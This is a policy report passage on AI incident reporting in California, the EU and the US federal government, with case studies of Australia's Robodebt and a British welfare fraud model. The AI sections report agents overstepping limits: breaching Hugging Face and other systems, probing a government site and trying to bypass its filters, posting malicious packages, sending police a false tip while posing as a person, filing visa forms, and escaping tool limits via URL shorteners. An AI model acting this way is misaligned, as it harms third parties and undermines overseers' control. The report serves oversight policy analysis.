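The narrow definition did more than confidentiality to limit what the state learned, because it meant that no report on the breach was required. It is less clear how much a compulsory report would have added. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on 9 July, its report would not have been due until 24 July, three days after the company publicly disclosed the attack. The report would also have needed only a date and a few sentences, less than OpenAI published.

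The earlier activity matters more because, if California had required developers to report any agent that circumvents their controls, whether or not harm resulted, officials might have heard about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might not have known what to do about it, though. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

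Confidentiality would have mattered if the breach had qualified and Hugging Face and OpenAI had then kept quiet. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the committee's paper. This is unusually direct evidence of one organisation learning from another's failure. A confidential report to Cal OES could not have prompted that review, because SB 53 gives the office no authority to send incident reports to other developers. The developers might have warned one another privately, but the law would not have required them to.

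The exemption does not stop a company from publishing its own account, so a wider definition and voluntary publicity could coexist. But voluntary publicity is unreliable. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. GovAI, a research organisation, observes in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

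It is also hard to tell how much the state is missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An office may receive no reports because there were few or no incidents that year, because the definition excludes most incidents, or because companies ignored the law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

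Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have raised the same doubts in all three states. The privacy association IAPP reports that New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

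The reports go to different kinds of agency. New York developers will report to an office in the Department of Financial Services, while Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency administers that state's law, according to KPMG. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of internal-use assessments, which may contain the information most relevant to national security. They think such an assessment is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

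The EU's AI Act does more than California's law to move reports between governments. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including some that decide who receives public benefits. A provider must normally report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The national authority must then notify the European Commission immediately, whereas in California an official decides whether to pass a report on. The EU duty may have little effect for now because an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

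Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The EU's definition of a serious incident also doesn't fit a cyberattack by a model well. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The only category that might fit the Hugging Face breach is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property.

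The Commission has tried to close this gap without changing the law. Its guidelines count a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, as does the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. The code gives signatories five days to report such a breach. OpenAI had signed the code and told the AI Office about Hugging Face. But neither document is binding. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, including some that tried to steal users' credentials.

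It is also uncertain how far the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model that mainly drove the attack. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale to the public on 9 July, which gave the EU stronger grounds for requiring a report. LawAI worries that an incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but still lets them exchange information and issue warnings across borders. The Commission and EU countries can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. An American agency could in principle learn about a Californian company's failure from the Commission even if California had received no report. Other developers might still learn nothing. GovAI points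 out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons across the industry.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep these reports from the public, at least at first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing a detailed report before the supplier had fixed such a flaw would help other attackers. Reports may also reveal how a company trains and monitors its models, which its competitors would like to know.

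The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies even though SB 53 makes reporting compulsory, because a developer has to judge for itself whether an incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that fears publicity can easily persuade itself that an incident doesn't, and confidentiality gives it less reason to do so.

Events in the summer of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether publicity discourages companies from disclosing failures. Publicity did not stop Anthropic and Meta from disclosing their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. But California's attorney general then opened an investigation into OpenAI, and members of Congress demanded its records. The next company to have a breach may notice that admitting it brought OpenAI more trouble than staying quiet would have. In July KQED noted that several other large developers had reported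 no similar events, which did not necessarily mean there had been none.

These reasons support keeping the reports from the public much more than keeping them from other agencies. The Department of Technology can protect a trade secret as well as Cal OES can. Even the law's critics mostly want to keep the reports confidential but let more people see them.

### Proposed changes

LawAI's proposals deal most directly with learning. They would require developers to report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm results. Companies would no longer have to estimate catastrophic risk to decide whether such events were reportable. Cal OES could share reports with other states that offered equivalent confidentiality and send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness. It could also publish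 urgent anonymised findings without waiting for the annual summary. To help ensure that the office had useful information to share, LawAI would also give it the power to compel records and testimony.

The GovAI brief overlaps with this but puts more weight on investigation. It proposes requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and developers would have to preserve specified data for them. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. To encourage candour, GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties when it reports early and honestly.

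Investigation and follow-up make a report more useful, but they also make filing one more burdensome for the company. A safe harbour from regulatory penalties might offset that burden, as it seems to have done for pilots in Denmark, but an AI company worried about its reputation or a lawsuit may care less about those penalties than a pilot does.

Other assessments are more favorable to the existing law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter policies. The state trusts developers to manage their own risks but gives public bodies ways to check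 what they claim. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

This is a reasonable defence of a modest law, but if the law's purpose is to gather evidence, a definition in its reporting rules that arguably misses the Hugging Face breach is a serious fault. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents, and they count how incoming reports are sorted among the early choices that will matter for years.

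### Amendments and the first summary

California had not amended SB 53 by mid-November 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two new laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed officials to recommend changes, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a range of loss-of-control cases. None of the four topics it listed concerned who should receive a report after a company files it.

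The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are still proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. But California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses notes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would probably not change what developers have to report until 2028.

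Cal OES's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The office has missed deadlines before. More than 100 of its legally required reports on fires and other disasters were years overdue, according to LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*.

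## AI failures at US federal agencies in 2026

Until October 2026, the federal government let AI companies decide whether to report their failures. In the months before, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing had collected data from federal websites in ways nobody intended, apparently tried to hack one of those sites, applied for visas and given police a false lead in a murder case. The agents did little damage, but the government bodies affected seem to have learned of the incidents only when a company or an outside researcher told them, in some cases months later.

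### From the first visa form to the public disclosures

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had taken publicly available information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen private information or changed anything. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, say only that this activity took place in the summer.

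The attempted hack came to light separately, when Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found it in publicly available web data. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, trace it to 17 June, when agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site that holds civil rights data on schools. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying that matches one in a public test of how well AI can search the web. Nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything, but at one point they made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters.

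Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The department then checked its systems and found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI had not reported this incident and said it was reviewing Transluce's evidence.

Anthropic's incidents became public two weeks later. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip as if it might know something about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

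Anthropic also told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the department processed none of them. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the applications were incomplete, and the model submitted them after practice versions of websites had failed to load. The other accounts do not mention either detail.

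| What the agents did | When | When the company noticed | When the affected body was told | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Tried to hack an Education Department site | 17 June | Unclear; outside researchers found it | 25 September | 25 September |
| Collected public data from the SEC and the Census Bureau | Summer | No date given | No date given | 25 September |
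| Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Submitted 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to tell the police. The visa applications followed a similar pattern. The one from May went unnoticed for roughly four months, and the company then took about two weeks to report it. So for most of the time, there was no failure report to keep confidential.

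### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

The agencies would have had difficulty reporting these incidents first because they could not easily tell that an AI was involved. The State Department receives millions of visa applications a year, and staff could not tell just from an application being odd that a machine had sent it. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police posed as a person. The Education Department might have noticed 200,000 requests, but it would still have had to distinguish an AI company's agents from ordinary nuisance traffic.

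If the Education Department had worked this out in June and told every other government body, the police probably wouldn't have acted differently in July, nor the State Department in August. The warning would have been about agents collecting data in bulk and probing a website for weaknesses, which gives little reason to expect false tips or visa applications. The police spam filter caught the tip anyway, and the State Department didn't process the forms.

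A warning could have been more useful to agencies that publish data. Cable and colleagues found similarly aggressive activity on the websites of the White House; the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce; the CDC; the SEC; and state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. They couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Agencies that knew what had happened to the Education Department could have searched their own traffic records for the same pattern and perhaps limited how fast visitors could make requests. How much this would have prevented depends on how much of the activity came after 17 June.

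Warning the companies would probably have done more good, because a company's changes to its testing protect every government website, whereas an agency can only protect its own. If somebody had traced the visa application in May back to Anthropic, the company might have corrected its test before the model submitted 19 more. After Anthropic found the false tip, it shut down the automated process responsible and added a check to future tests. It has also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

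OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had also given companies a public warning. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and published the review on 30 July. By then its models had already submitted the first visa application and the false tip, but Anthropic did not discover either for another two months, probably because they happened in other kinds of test. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's failure, but it seems to have looked mainly at the same kind of test.

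The next discovery came three days after OpenAI's September disclosure, when Anthropic found the false tip. The disclosure may have prompted that discovery, but Anthropic had been publishing the results of its own reviews since July and might have found the tip anyway.

Agencies also had some public warning in August, when former officials said that autonomous agents could intrude on government systems unintentionally, as DiMolfetta reported. It's not clear that any agency acted on it. Such a general warning is hard to act on because agencies can't tell from it which website to check or what to look for.

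OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had just reported about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The visa forms and the false tip also involved agents writing to other people's sites. If OpenAI had published this earlier episode promptly, Anthropic might have checked whether its own agents were doing the same. OpenAI had no obligation to publish, and no public-records exemption or classification rule was involved.

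### Agencies that asked not to be named

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name any of the organisations. Anthropic says that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. The report also gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would.

The result is close to a de-identified report. It sorts the behaviour into four categories:

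- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to escape the limits of a tool

An agency that accepts forms from the public can learn something from the form incident without knowing whose form it was. But an agency that knows only the category of the software flaw can't tell whether it runs the affected product. Anthropic says it notified each agency involved, so those agencies should know about the flaw, but others that use the same product may not.

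Two of the victims did not stay anonymous. By the day Anthropic published, the Philadelphia police had issued their own statement and a State Department official had described the visa applications to reporters. Neither body had much to be embarrassed about. An agency whose server had run an AI agent's commands might be more embarrassed, and may be one of those that asked Anthropic for discretion.

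### The White House demand for immediate notice

The federal response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Cross says President Trump created on 4 October. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The term does not imply that the systems are cleverer than people. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

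Anthropic briefed the Force on 9 October. The same day, the Force's leaders said that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional". They expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected bodies and the public, which is hard to reconcile with the wish of some of those bodies to stay unnamed.

The demand's wording is stronger than its legal basis. The statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce in full, cites no statute and sets no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes an accord that Trump and AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". A company that ignored the demand would risk the government's displeasure, which may be enough to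 persuade a firm that wants federal contracts to comply. It is less clear what would compel a company that didn't sign.

The statement also doesn't define "incident". The false tip surely counts. But OpenAI says that most of the activity it has reviewed involved routine research on public web pages, and that telling an organisation about unexpected behaviour doesn't mean there was a security incident. If companies have to report every such visit, the useful reports may be hard to find. If companies can decide for themselves what counts, the federal rule will have the same weakness as California's.

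It is also unclear whether "immediately" counts from the day a company discovers an incident or from the incident itself. If it counts from discovery, the Philadelphia police could have heard nine days earlier, but the rule could not have shortened the 72 days before the discovery. A company that monitored its agents less closely would also have fewer incidents to report. If it counts from the incident, companies have a reason to monitor their agents more closely, but an honest company that finds an old failure will already be late when it reports it.

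The Force's tone may also discourage candour. The Force described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent", although the company had reported them itself. It also told all companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Unlike Denmark's rules for pilots, its statement offers no confidentiality or protection from prosecution to a company that comes forward early.

### Who will see the federal reports

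The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. They agreed to ask the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability".

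Michael's job is to build the reporting system, which Stan describes as an early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) and other problems. This list only partly matches the events of 2026. Jailbreaks are attacks by outsiders, but nobody tricked Claude into applying for a visa. A system designed mainly around attacks might still collect control incidents like this one under "other problems", but its reporting form and the people reading it would probably be less suited to them.

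The Force's statement does not say who in government will read the reports, or whether they will be classified or exempt from FOIA. If the Pentagon holds the reports, they will be agency records that anyone can request, but Exemption 4 would probably let the Pentagon withhold much of the information that companies keep private. If the reports stay with the President's closest advisers, FOIA may not apply, because courts have held that it does not cover White House staff whose only role is to advise the President.

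For other federal agencies, the important question is whether the reports are classified, because the people who run a visa website, for example, seldom hold clearances and could not read classified reports. The head of the intelligence agencies leads the Force, which calls reporting a national security obligation, so some reports may well be classified. But the Force also insists on openness with victims and the public, which suggests that they would not be.

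City and state bodies can't count on federal agencies to share reports, so they depend more on AI companies to notify them. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip directly from Anthropic, two days before the Force made its statement. Any federal system that replaced direct notice with a report to the federal government would leave city and state bodies worse off.

### Ten voluntary practices

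In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for AI developers. NSA (2026) announced the document on 20 October and strongly encouraged organisations to adopt it. The practices are voluntary, although the Force had called disclosure "not optional" less than two weeks earlier.

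NIST, NSA and CISA divide the practices into five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The three reporting practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Separating these tasks is sensible because their audiences need different information. The police needed to know which tip was false, the public did not need that detail, and another developer would mainly want to know how the test had gone wrong.

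The document also covers near misses, in which an agent almost causes a control incident. The agencies ask companies to set criteria for recognising both kinds of event and scoring their severity, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now two companies could score the same event differently. That matters for a rule of immediate disclosure, which needs some way to distinguish an agent that reads too many census tables from one that breaks into a server.

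Two of the earlier practices would have done more to prevent the incidents in the table than the reporting practices. The agencies advise companies to limit an agent's internet access, where possible to a list of approved sites. A model confined to such a list could not have carried out invented tasks on random webpages. The agencies also advise companies to monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work, which addresses the long delay before Anthropic and OpenAI noticed anything.

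Another recommendation is that companies set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. An official who saw a suspicious form could then ask a developer whether its agents had sent it. This only helps if the official can guess which developer to ask, which would be easier if agents identified themselves when they visited a website.

### Lessons from buying AI

The agencies could not easily have known what had happened to them in the incidents above. That excuse does not apply to the AI systems they buy, because they choose the product, sign the contract and employ the people who find out whether it works. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2026 that agencies did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI.

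Someone knew the lesson, but nobody had to record it in a form that a buyer elsewhere could use. The same was often true in the American hospitals. Secrecy does not explain this, because no exemption stops an agency from writing down what went wrong with its own purchase or, in most cases, from telling other federal agencies.

The White House budget office had already ordered a place for agencies to share such lessons. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-22, gave the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, 200 days to develop an online repository of information about buying AI. Only executive branch agencies can use it, so an agency can contribute without worrying about press coverage.

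The memo calls for tools, resources and good practice, such as standard contract clauses and negotiated prices, but not for failure reports. An agency could comply fully by sharing its contract for a benefits chatbot without mentioning that the chatbot had given claimants wrong advice. Another agency might then copy the contract and buy the same product. State benefits offices cannot use the repository, although they may be buying from the same suppliers.

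Most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of the ways they use AI, leaving out certain sensitive uses. Each entry gives a system's purpose and stage of development. For uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it also describes how the agency manages risk. The entries do not include a record of the systems' errors. An agency can mark a system as retired without explaining whether it failed, cost too much or had done its job.

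Agencies could still use the inventories to warn one another. An agency that finds a fault in its chatbot can look up which others have reported similar chatbots and phone them. This would take little effort because the government already publishes the information, but somebody in the first agency has to think of it. Neither the inventories nor the repository would have included the visa applications or the attempted hack, because both cover AI that agencies use or buy, and those agents belonged to someone else.

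## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and Britain

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. Robodebt is a good test of learning between agencies because two departments shared responsibility for it. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and collected the debts. A royal commission later obtained more than 958,000 government documents, so researchers can see who held each warning and what they did with it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of the scheme.

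### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt instead took earnings employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly across fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. They claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report earning nothing. The system divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treats them as having earned A$1,000 in each, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplification), the false debt is 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, here A$650.

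Human Services had rarely used averaging before, and then usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. Staff had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand. Robodebt was meant to cover about 867,000 possible overpayments, and recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier.

The department had evidence that averaging would go wrong. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual result, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond, so averaging would often go unchallenged. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but never sent it to her.

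The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide.

Robodebt used rule-based automation, not machine learning, and a clerk with a calculator could have done the averaging. It still matters for AI because officials decide whether to share a warning, and they would have had the same reasons to suppress this one if a trained model had produced the debts. Robodebt should even have been an easier case than a trained model, since anyone who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it.

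### Who saw the warnings

In late 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department passed the advice on to Human Services, and in February 2015 the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief stating that the scheme would need legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required.

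The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services by saying that the scheme would not involve averaging. It cleared Morrison, who later became prime minister, and found that he had relied on his departments' advice. But the royal commission had earlier concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question.

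Social Services also tended not to share legal advice unless asked, because its officials feared losing legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential. The royal commission doubted that this was sound. The privilege belonged to the Australian government as a whole, so one department could show advice to another without losing the privilege. The US Justice Department had reached a similar conclusion about public-records exemptions in 1983.

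From 2016, people who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to win. The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. Its then president explained in a speech that this was for privacy and historical reasons (Kyrou 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it.

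On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging could not legally prove a debt. Human Services decided it had no grounds to appeal, but kept averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The official who ran the department's appeals branch admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

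An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, someone in the department recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Nobody had classified the first-tier rulings, and the tribunal could have published them with the names removed. While they stayed unpublished, Human Services could lose repeatedly without other claimants finding out.

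The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 after widespread press coverage. Social Services gave him new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, but withheld the 2014 advice. When he asked again, it sent the earlier advice too, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address its concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official, at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for years.

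| Warning | Who had it | Who else needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, late 2014 | Social Services; Human Services knew the substance | Cabinet and the Ombudsman | Officials left it out of the Cabinet proposal and gave it to the Ombudsman late, with a false explanation |
| Tribunal rulings, from 2016 | Human Services and the claimants involved | Social Services, other claimants and other tribunal members | Human Services neither appealed nor followed them |
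| Draft advice from an outside law firm, August 2018 | Some Social Services officials | The minister and the head of Social Services | Nobody finalised it or acted on it |
| The Solicitor-General's advice, 24 September 2019 | Human Services, by then called Services Australia | Social Services | It reached Social Services on 7 November |

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income on 19 November 2019, and closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

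### Whether the lesson was withheld, unread or ignored

Officials had recorded the lesson many times. They withheld it from Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and the head of appeals did not read the most important ruling. But Human Services, which was best placed to stop the scheme, mostly ignored what it already knew.

Secrecy probably affected the Ombudsman's inquiry. If he had received the 2014 advice at the start, without the false explanation, he might well have questioned the scheme's legality in public. But he had the advice before he published, and he accepted an explanation that the royal commission thought made no sense. In 2019 he drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, then dropped it after Human Services objected.

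Human Services would have learned nothing new if the tribunal had published its rulings, but other claimants could have used them in their own arguments, and tribunal members who accepted averaging would have had a reason to reconsider. Publicity alone did not change the government's position. Newspapers were full of reports of wrongly calculated debts by January 2017, and ministers responded by attacking the people who complained. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 finally made the government change course because they threatened to produce a binding public judgment. If claimants and their lawyers had been able to read Carney's ruling in March 2017, they might have brought such a case up to two years sooner.

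So publication would have worked here mainly by putting pressure on an agency that already knew about its failure, much as it did with the American mine operators. But Social Services might have learned something. It took little interest in the tribunal cases until mid-2018, when Human Services referred one to it. That ruling and an academic article by Carney prompted it to seek outside legal advice, which nobody then acted on.

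### Unlawful cancellations after Robodebt

Robodebt's main fault was public knowledge by the end of 2019, and the royal commission's account of it was public by July 2023. If secrecy had been the main obstacle to learning, other Australian agencies should then have checked whether their own automated decisions were lawful.

The Targeted Compliance Framework suggests that at least one agency did not check well enough. Introduced in 2018, the framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs it with Services Australia. A 2022 change in the law required officials to use discretion before cancelling someone's payments, but nobody updated the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

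An automated system in Australia cancelled welfare payments 964 times between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful in August 2025. The employment department had also failed to build a safeguard that the law required for automated decisions, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Quality checks missed the problem for more than two years, which the Ombudsman found especially concerning after Robodebt (IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*).

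Secrecy about Robodebt can't explain this. Services Australia had itself run Robodebt, under its old name, and the cancellations continued for a year after the royal commission reported. But Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start, whereas the compliance system stopped matching the law when the law changed. An official could have read everything about income averaging without suspecting this error. To find it, someone had to draw the more general lesson that automated decisions need regular legal checks, and then do the checks.

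Officials were more open with the Ombudsman this time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recounts that employment department staff briefed his office on 27 November 2024 about potentially unlawful cancellations, nine days before the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, raised its own concerns. In 2017 officials had hidden the legal problem from the Ombudsman. One case is not enough to tell whether the royal commission's criticism caused the change, but openness would be a reasonable lesson for a department to have learned from it.

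The department accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). It also agreed not to resume cancellations until it had corrected the errors, as AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports. In December the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on how the agencies were putting the cancellations right and overseeing decisions by the outside firms that provide employment services.

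### What Australia changed

The clearest reform concerns unpublished rulings. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy. The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Human Services had sent written submissions to Carney's hearing but no representative.

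Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017. He may be right, but a department can still avoid an awkward ruling by settling beforehand. In 2019 Human Services recalculated the first Federal Court applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end her claim.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that Social Services and Services Australia commit to sharing legal advice with each other where their work overlaps, and that departments attach such advice to Cabinet proposals. In February 2026 the government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had implemented the recommendations on legal advice to Cabinet and on cooperating with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers.

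Those assurances did not cover the two recommendations aimed most directly at automation. One proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The other proposed a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Under both, the government had only to "consider" the change, so it could comply without making it.

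The government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt royal commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. The commission also made an unnumbered 57th recommendation, to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. That exemption can keep a failure hidden for a long time. The technologist Justin Warren requested documents on Robodebt's origins in 2017, and the former Administrative Appeals Tribunal eventually ordered the release of one of the twelve in dispute, according to the Grata Fund, which funds public-interest litigation.

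### The British fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for universal credit advances, which go to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model scores each request for risk before the department pays, as DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes. In the 2024–25 financial year, the department made 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion.

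For years Britain's Department for Work and Pensions refused freedom-of-information requests about its use of automated tools. In July 2022 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, confirmed that the department was using machine learning to detect fraud in universal credit, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The auditors had access to information that the public lacked, and their published report revealed more than repeated requests had.

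The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later requested and obtained an 11-page internal "fairness analysis" of the model. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Disparities in whom the model flags may mean that some groups face more checks and longer waits, but they do not prove that anyone wrongly lost money, because staff make the final decision.

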